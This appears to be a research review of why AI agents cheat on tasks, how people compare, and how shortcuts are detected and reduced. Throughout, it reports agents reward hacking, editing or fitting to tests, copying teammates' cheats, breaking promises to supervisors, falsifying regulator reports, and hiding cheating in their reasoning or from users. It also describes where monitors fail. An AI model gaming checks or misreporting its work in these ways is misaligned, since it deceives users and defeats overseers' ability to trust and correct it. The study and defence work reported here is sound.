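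The researchers made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy tended to use the style its documents attributed to the grader, the snapshot was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

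The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because a model might then recognise a test and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

They repeated this with three features of coding style, and also set the grader against users and an invented European law. Across 14 coding tests, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. Of the four main tests, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

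Højmark and colleagues then tested a more serious conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
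|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

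When the researchers tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly pointed to the grader in three of four tests. A constant bias toward the grader would not explain a rise from one snapshot to the next. The bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues do cite signs of something similar elsewhere. Anthropic found that about 5% of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

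### Telling agents not to cheat

Asking o3 not to cheat on the METR task described earlier made no difference. If agents cheat because they don't know that cheating is unwanted, the request should have helped. METR also tried other requests in June 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Request added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to the intended methods | 95% |
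| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

METR ran the "do not cheat" version 20 times, and the other percentages are consistent with 20 runs each. With samples that small, even the gap between 95% and 70% would arise by chance about 9% of the time. We therefore can't conclude that asking for intended methods made o3 cheat more, or that the last two requests made it cheat less, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

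A threat worked better in a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. Asked to speed up a training script, o3 cheated in all ten runs. It still cheated when the prompt said it could not copy the finished model and had to train its own, and when the author rewrote the whole prompt more clearly. When the author added that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance, but a language model judged the runs, and the author had checked that model on only a few examples.

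Instructions have worked better on some other models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models mostly from 2025 and found that explicitly forbidding an exploit substantially reduced cheating but did not end it. Giving models a way to stop if they couldn't do the task had a similar effect.

Newer models still break explicit rules, but how often depends on the model and the situation. Some of the cheating in AISI's 2026 security tests was explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the experiments described next, every agent had clear instructions not to cheat. One OpenAI model from 2026 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

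Instructions may also fail if training keeps rewarding what they forbid. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with four small open models, in which almost all the submissions that passed were reward hacks. Prompts that discouraged hacking delayed it and slightly reduced it, but the two Qwen models then hid or disguised nearly all their hacks in their written reasoning.

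### Seeing a teammate cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, published in November 2026, on how this affects cheating. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and about 80% of the agents ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The tasks were programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one wrong test that made every correct program fail. The rules forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and agents could stop and report the faulty test instead. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' submitted programs. An automatic check usually labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted programs that cheated and rejected correct ones.

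The first-round cheating mentioned earlier began while the file was still empty. Vaid traced it to one sentence telling agents that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file but weren't given the sentence.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teammates were working on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the others.

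Vaid also planted cheats in the file, which avoids this difficulty. Adding one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. The effect is still large, but the starting rates vary a lot with the model and the set-up.

Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been rejected. When the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% of agents cheated, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, 59 also cheated.

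Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose file had been empty on the first problem too. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%), so the carryover seems to depend on the agent still being able to see the earlier conversation.

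Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No work in these networks was labelled "accepted". On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheaters.

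Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it. When one teammate had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 if they received one and 2 if they received two.

Unlike every OpenAI model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, so the result may not apply to others. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

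Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. While working around a fault in the grader, one agent found a gap that let it pass off unproven claims as proofs. It saved this for future runs, describing it as a breakthrough. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

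Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to know how much a bad example increases cheating. In the OpenAI incident where agents shared exploits on a message board, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Vaid avoided that problem by planting the cheats, but every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test.

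### What is behind the cheating?

There are at least four explanations for why an agent cheats, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Misread intent | Clear instructions stop the cheating |
| Imitation of human text | Models cheat about as much before reinforcement learning as after it, and copy those around them |
| A habit of finishing at any cost | Agents cheat when honest work is failing, whatever the grader rewards, and less if they have an acceptable way to stop |
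| A learned drive for reward | Cheating rises and falls with what the agent believes the grader rewards |

Some agents cheat because they misunderstand what the user wants. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a note to the file that said the test was known to be wrong cut GPT-4.1's copying rate from 86% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%. Some of those agents may have taken the test as a guide to what the user wanted. A misunderstanding could also explain why models in AISI's tests often didn't call their own cheating wrong, as The Next Web reports.

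But clearer instructions made no difference in the small replication with o3, and 81% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents still copied with the note. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same written rule, so the rule was clear enough. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* adds that models often seem to know they are going against instructions and take steps to hide it from users, which a misunderstanding would not explain.

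Imitation of human text can't explain why cheating increases during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared pairs of model versions trained on the same original text, and the later version cheated more. Imitation is a more convincing explanation for copying. People break rules more readily when they see others do it and get away with it, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about people. Vaid found the copying effect in Llama-3.1-8B too, a small 2024 model that predates most reinforcement learning for reasoning.

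Agents may also copy a cheat simply because it shows them a method that works. Among agents working alone, 12 of 60 cheated after seeing a working cheat with no author attached, compared with 4 of 60 that saw no cheat. Attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference in that experiment. In the team experiments, though, the same cheat spread more when the file called it accepted, so approval seems to matter too.

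Agents cheat less when they have a way to stop, which fits the idea that they cheat out of a habit of finishing tasks. A model that acted only to raise its score would gain little by stopping, unless it expected credit for doing so. The habit also fits Vaid's finding that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when given an empty file. Thaman's finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks doesn't favor either explanation, because a model seeking reward would do the same.

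A habit of finishing tasks does not easily explain the results for late o3. A model that always put finishing first would have kept breaking its promise whatever the grader rewarded, but late o3 broke it only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The threat of disqualification also counts against this explanation, because it changed what o3 would gain by cheating, while the clearer instructions only gave o3 more information about the task.

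Other training experiments also support the idea that models can learn a drive for reward. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards it could earn by editing test files. The grader's supposed preference shifted this model's coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the model had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a visible payoff, such as a score or a balance, even at the expense of the real task, and that the model can do this in kinds of task it had not trained on.

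But a drive for reward does not easily explain why so many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that were labelled in the file as rejected or penalised. They may have trusted the visible tests more than the label, since they could run those tests and see the cheat pass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also points out that a model might instead want each of its actions reinforced, or want people to deploy it, and that these aims are plausible for the same reasons as a desire for reward. The experiments so far do little to distinguish between these three aims.

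More than one explanation is probably right, and the balance may differ between models. The best evidence for a drive for reward comes from o3 before any safety training, whereas Vaid tested finished products. A more direct test would combine the two methods by training GPT-5.6 Luna on documents saying that graders punish copied cheats, then showing it a teammate's cheat. If it stopped copying, that would favour a drive for reward. If it believed the documents and still copied the cheat, habit or imitation would be the better explanation.

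## Do people cheat in the same ways?

People also fake results, use forbidden help and tailor their work to the test. No published experiment seems to have given people and agents the same task with the same tempting shortcut and counted how many of each took it, so it is mostly unknown which group cheats more often. The closest direct test measured only whether people and AI models obey when someone tells them to cheat.

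### Obeying an instruction to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used two laboratory games. In the first, a player saw ten die rolls, reported each one, and earned the reported number in cents. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the study, 390 participants wrote instructions telling an agent how to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then acted as agents. Both the people and GPT-4 received instructions meant for people and instructions meant for machines, without being told which was which, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

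People and models nearly always followed honest instructions, but they differed when the person writing the instructions wanted all sixes. In a later round with four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. About half of the human agents refused.

The second game resembles filing a tax return. Players earn money by sorting odd and even numbers, then report their income. The Red Cross gets 35% of whatever they report, so someone who earned a dollar keeps 65 cents by telling the truth and the whole dollar by reporting nothing. The models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully, while people obeyed about 25% to 40% across the two games.

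Refusing to cheat cost the human agents only about ten cents on average. They could earn five cents for each die roll they reported as the writer wanted, but only one of their four sets of instructions counted for payment. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, which paid even when reported honestly. People might refuse less often if their job depended on obeying.

The models are from 2023 and 2024, so these rates don't describe current agents. Obeying an instruction to cheat is also different from the unprompted cheating in earlier sections. A model that always followed instructions would cheat every time in this experiment and never in a test that clearly forbade cheating.

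Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll game, GPT-4's most common response was to refuse, whichever warning it got and wherever the warning appeared. The other three models still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. In the tax game, even the milder warnings usually worked in that position, except with Llama. However, a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a warning against it.

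### Cheating without being told to

Many laboratory studies have measured how often people cheat unprompted. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), 40% to nearly 70% of participants are usually fully honest, and a 2019 review put cheating at about 50% across common games. Yet 95% of Köbis and colleagues' participants reported their own rolls honestly. One likely reason is that the dice appeared on a computer screen, which gave participants less privacy than rolling real dice.

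*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in situations that would also tempt people to cheat. In one, an agent designs proteins so that a manager can assess its ability, and a leftover log shows where to find a colleague's designs. In another, the agent does arithmetic in a timed interview that forbids code. The overall cheating scores of nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

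These tests would also work with a human control group, but the published comparison covers only agents. We can't tell from it whether Grok 4.7 is any less honest than an unsupervised job candidate with access to the answers.

There is also little evidence on cheating by the people who provide human baselines. No agent benchmark seems to have published a cheating rate for them, although some take precautions. METR recorded its contractors' screens partly to guard against cheating. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, barred its two human participants from the benchmark's repository to prevent leaks.

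A few studies report the suspected cheating they caught. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' written output, excluded two human responses whose formatting suggested that a language model had written them. Köbis and colleagues excluded 41 of 993 participants from one of their tax experiments as probable bots. One check was a line of white text on a white background, telling the reader to give hazelnut as their favourite ice cream. These figures leave out anyone who cheated more carefully.

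### Shortcuts at work

Online workers started using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model.

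*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the rate of language model use at about 30% when the instructions didn't mention the models, so using one was a shortcut but not clearly cheating. Asking workers not to use models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Workers who used a model after being asked not to were cheating.

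Some teachers have cheated in a way that is closer to an agent editing its tests. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago school results for suspicious answer patterns and for sudden gains that disappeared the following year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that even small changes in incentives strongly affected cheating.

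Researchers can cheat without inventing data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed about 2,000 psychologists. More than half admitted that they had decided whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. This produces false findings, because a researcher can stop as soon as chance gives a significant result. Fewer than 2% admitted to falsifying data.

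These percentages count people who have ever done this, so they are not comparable with agents' cheating rates, which usually count runs. A psychologist who did this once in 20 years counts the same in the survey as one who does it every month.

### Paying for what is measured

Economists have a standard explanation for why targets distort work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured parts draws effort toward them and away from the rest.

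A teacher might have ten hours a week to divide between test practice and encouraging curiosity. If the school's bonus works out to $5 for each hour of test practice, a teacher who cares only about pay will spend all ten hours on it. With a flat salary, the teacher loses no pay by dividing the time as the school would like. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat wage can be the best contract when the unmeasured work is important enough and people will do some work without a bonus.

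Putting more effort into the part that is measured isn't necessarily dishonest. A teacher who spends ten hours on test practice has done what the school pays for, while one who changes pupils' answers has cheated. Agents also put more effort into what is measured. In SpecBench, they did much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a flat wage, because a model learns nothing about which behaviour to repeat if every attempt gets the same score. Developers therefore have to score some attempts higher than others, and this training doesn't directly encourage any part of the job that doesn't affect the score.

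### The same data and the same choices

Data analysis allows a closer comparison, because people and agents can work on the same question with the same files. In one study, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task 20 times each to Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They then repeated it with two other prompts. One told the agent that it believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, and the other told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how often each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

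| Analysts | Neutral | Anti-immigration views | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 8% | 8% | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Codex | 15% | 20% | 25% |

There were so few runs that only Claude Code's jump to 90% is clearly more than chance. Its estimates barely changed, but its conclusions did. With the neutral prompt, ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When it was told to favour the hypothesis, only two conclusions quoted such a rule. Like the die-roll game, this test measures obedience, and no human team received the same instruction.

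Beliefs alone had more effect in Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given opposing views on immigration, and each tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

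The two studies' results may differ because their methods did. Miao and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the results an agent produced. Bias can affect a chosen result more than an average. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, rather than one belief and a neutral prompt.

Miao and colleagues then used agents to map the range of results that reasonable analyses of the data could produce. They found 13.5% of the human analyses in the most extreme 5% of that range, which suggests that some researchers had favoured results they liked. But the human results may also have been extreme because people analyse data differently from agents. Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of statistical models from different groups and found no exact match.

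Agents also make this kind of selection much cheaper. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher looking for a particular result could run 100 for $168. The selection would be hard to catch, since most human reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40 agent analyses they checked.

### What holds people and agents back

People risk their reputation when they cheat. A freelancer caught cheating may get a bad rating and lose future work, while an agent usually starts its next run with no memory of the last one. The developer's reputation may suffer, but that affects the model only if the developer changes the model's training or instructions.

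Fear of being caught also affects whether people cheat. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes how a contestant in a security competition might weigh the advantage of breaking a rule on AI use against the chance of being caught and the penalty. Organisers can make detection more likely by interviewing the top teams about the hardest problems.

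Agents don't respond as reliably to this risk. In BlueDot Impact's small replication, o3 cheated less when threatened with disqualification, but Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in runs where they suspected a test of their honesty. People seem more sensitive to who they are dealing with. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person.

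Conscience and professional pride can restrain people even when nobody is watching. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. This restraint weakens when they can get someone or something else to lie without asking outright. About 75% of participants chose honest rules when they had to give a simple program a rule for each die roll, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The 15% may understate honesty, because the researchers counted every other setting as at least partial cheating.

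An agent can state a principle and break it immediately. In one CheatBench run, the checker had rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's protein designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next command.

Fatigue can make a person more or less likely to cheat. A tired person may skip a check, but may also give up before finding a way round the rules. An agent doesn't get tired, so it can keep looking for a loophole for as long as its budget allows.

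Agents therefore depend mainly on training and instructions to keep them from cheating, and the results vary widely. In CheatBench, reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but didn't end it, and telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to submit its own work raised its score.

### One habit, thousands of copies

Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to share habits more than different people do. If 100 firms each hire a bookkeeper, and 4% of bookkeepers invent figures when they can't read a bill, about four firms will get invented figures. If all the firms instead use one model, and there is a 4% chance that it has this habit, the average is still four, but there is a 4% chance that all 100 firms get invented figures and a 96% chance that none do.

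Copies of an AI agent may also be poor at checking each other. If three people each independently miss a false figure one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. Three copies that tend to miss the same errors could all miss it nearly one time in ten.

The behaviour of real AI agents is only partly uniform. GPT-6 Sol had a cheating rate of 100% in four of CheatBench's ten categories and 0% in software engineering, so it was consistent within some kinds of task but not across them. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, two typical Codex analyses had a similarity score of 0.70, while two human analyses scored about 0.45. Claude Code's analyses varied about as much as people's.

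*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) used different models and prompts to create variety. But agents that start out different can become more alike if they see each other's work, as in Vaid's experiments. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that AI analysts varied at largely the same decision points as people, and that any convergence seemed to come from copying examples rather than judging which analysis was better.

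One advantage of uniformity is that a developer who finds bad behavior in a model can correct it in every copy at once, while an employer who catches one dishonest bookkeeper still has to check the others.

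## How can real work be told from a shortcut, and cheating be reduced?

No single check catches every shortcut, but a few minutes of tracing figures to their sources can expose some of the worst ones. Agents cheat less when they have a sound task, clear limits and an honest way to give up. Developers can reduce cheating further through training, although some training methods only hide bad behaviour until a particular situation triggers it.

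Anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work can choose from four checks, listed roughly in order of the effort they take. The break-even rule limits how much checking is worthwhile for a given task, so on a small job it may only make sense to trace a few figures.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the work and trace a few figures | Invented data, missing parts | Scattered errors, correct figures in a faulty analysis |
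| Run tests the agent never saw | Programs fitted to the visible tests, features that don't work together | Correct answers copied from elsewhere, anything the new tests leave out |
| Run the agent again without access to published answers | Answers found online or in a project's history | Answers memorised during training |
| Read the trajectory, or have a model screen it | Lookups, altered tests, deleted work, false claims about what the agent did | Subtle cases in long records |

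### Tracing figures

It is better to start with the finished work than with the agent's own summary, because Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mention their errors or departures from the instructions. For the attendance report, a manager could pick ten employees at random and count their late arrivals in the monthly sheets.

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a manager who checks ten entries has a 97% chance of finding an error if 30% of the entries are wrong, but only a 40% chance if 5% are. At the 5% error rate, the manager would need to check 45 entries to have a 90% chance. Tracing therefore works well for detecting wholesale invention, as with the scanned bills, but poorly for detecting scattered mistakes.

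A correct figure can still come from the wrong source, as when an agent replaced a user's company reports with copies from the web. Asking for the file and page behind each figure makes such a swap easier to spot, as long as someone opens a few of the files.

Checking a website or program requires using it as well as looking at it. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) trained a model to build web pages and had another model score them. When the scoring model saw only screenshots and code, the first model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen when the scores were based on using the page in a real browser. A person checking a web page should likewise fill in its forms and open its menus.

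### Tests the agent has not seen

The gap between a program's visible and hidden test scores puts an upper limit on how much test-fitting raised the visible score. Suppose the hidden tests cover the same requirements and are no easier than the visible ones. A program that passes 35% of the hidden tests should then pass at least 35% of the visible tests without test-fitting. If it passes all the visible tests, test-fitting can explain at most 65 percentage points of that score. It may explain much less, because a program written without test-fitting can also score lower on the hidden tests if they are harder.

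Zhao and colleagues give scores for three programs from SpecBench. Two are compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, and both came from the same agent run.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Most that test-fitting can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Compiler, early version | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Compiler, final version | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

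Reading the code shows how much of each gap came from fitting to the tests. The database's gap came from poor design rather than a deliberate exploit. The final compiler was a 2,900-line table of stored answers, so its whole score was fake. The early version was a real compiler, but the software managing the run kept the table because it did best on the visible tests, and a client who looked only at those tests would have done the same.

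Even a large set of tests can leave out a whole type of behaviour. Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed an established collection of more than 900 test programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests. It failed mostly because it accepted invalid programs, which the established tests didn't include. New tests should therefore include some cases where the right response is an error message.

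### Removing published answers

Hidden tests can't detect a copied answer, because a correct copy passes them too. The remedy is to rerun the agent without access to the answer, as Cursor did in its audit of SWE-bench Pro.

Blocking the obvious ways to cheat may not be enough. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from its training projects and cut off the internet wherever a task didn't need it. Its model still retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. Runs in which the model tampered with tests passed only 47.3% of the time, so tampering no longer seemed to help. These are correlations, and the model may have used different shortcuts on tasks of different difficulty.

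This check matters most to people choosing an agent by its benchmark score. A manager who has an agent write the company's own attendance report can usually skip the check, because there is no published answer to copy.

### Reading the trajectory

The trajectory shows how the agent got its result, but it may contain hundreds of steps. A reader with little time could look at the steps just before the agent reported success, and any where it went online, changed a test or switched methods after an error.

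Some evidence suggests that the last steps of an agent's work deserve the most attention. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a trial in which a model reviewed a coding agent's proposed actions as the agent worked. When the model reviewed every step, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. When it reviewed only the last 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost. The trial measured whether review improved the work, so it doesn't show how much cheating a reviewer would catch.

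A model can screen far more trajectories than a person can read, but it misses a lot of cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 trajectories covering 54 kinds of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits. If 10% of an agent's runs involve cheating, and the screening model catches 63% of those with no false alarms, about 4% of the runs it clears will still involve cheating.

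The reviewer should be separate from the agent that did the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested 17 ways of adding checks to a scaffold on seven models. Instructing or reminding the agent to check produced modest gains that varied by model. The overall results supported independent review.

Self-review has had mixed results. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents check their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever their visible score improved. The share of tasks with a better visible score but no real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on programs for graphics chips, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

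When agents work in a team, their results should be checked before they share them, because Vaid's agents readily copied cheats that the system had accepted.

### Giving the agent a fair task

A faulty task can make honest success impossible. The Qwen team built an agent that checks whether a programming task has clear instructions and tests that match them. Some instructions relied on private chat messages that the agent couldn't read, and some tests expected a spelling mistake in the output. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than the others. Several failed attempts at a task are therefore a reason to check the task before blaming the agent.

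Adding more visible tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet more demands at once.

Clear instructions can have a large effect on cheating. Zhong and colleagues measured this on ImpossibleBench, using tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Every version of the instructions banned changing the tests. The strictest also told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around faulty tests. The table shows how often 2025 models cheated before and after two kinds of change.

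| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
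| Option to hand the task to a person | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions worked much better on short contest problems than on repairs to large projects. They also did more than forbid cheating, which may be why they helped with o3 when METR's simple request not to cheat had failed. For the attendance report, a manager might write: "Count from the monthly sheets, not the yearly summary. If you can't read a sheet, name it and leave it out."

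The option to hand over a task let the agent end its run by reporting an error in the task. This reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models, and it slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks. That small loss is worth accepting if a false result would do a lot of damage, but a manager has to be willing to accept an honest "I can't do this".

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest success. Making them read-only restored honest success and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code that recognised particular test inputs. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

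### Dividing the work

A person can also do the steps that an agent is likely to fail or fake. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work by how easily a program can do each step.

| Level | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Readily programmable | Cleaning a spreadsheet with 10,000 entries | The agent, because code is faster and makes fewer errors than manual editing |
| Half programmable | Designing a logo | Either, depending on the tools, because code can draw a logo but there is no direct way to program a good one |
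| Less programmable | Reading figures from scanned bills | A person, because text-recognition software may fail |

Their trial with Manus, described earlier, divided the work this way. A person gathered the files, and the agent did the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. If that figure excludes the time spent gathering the files, the real saving was smaller.

Dividing work between people and agents works best with whole steps, such as "find the files" or "analyse the data", because handing over individual clicks would take too much coordination. It also removes a reason to cheat, since an agent that receives the bills as a typed table has no need to invent the figures. This division will change as agents get better at reading images and using screens, so a step that needed a person in 2025 may not need one now.

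### Penalising shortcuts in training

Developers can act earlier by making sure shortcuts don't earn a reward. The Qwen team added a monitor to the training of a coding model. The monitor recorded the commands the model ran, the files it opened and the sites it visited, and reduced the reward when these matched a known shortcut. Another agent regularly read records of new runs to find shortcuts the monitor didn't yet cover, and the team added those to the monitor's list.

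The team then tested models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. With the monitor, the average share of runs that passed by a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counted every pass would have ranked the model that took fewer shortcuts lower.

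The same monitor both penalised and measured shortcuts, so the 0.56% excludes any it couldn't detect. The rise in clean passes is stronger evidence of real improvement, though it could also include a few undetected shortcuts.

This monitor judged the model's actions. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is riskier, because Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this can teach the model to hide its intention to cheat and carry on cheating. The developer then loses one of the best sources of evidence about what the model is doing.

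### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on programming tasks can make a model behave badly in other ways. Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a model about exploits, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those exploits worked.

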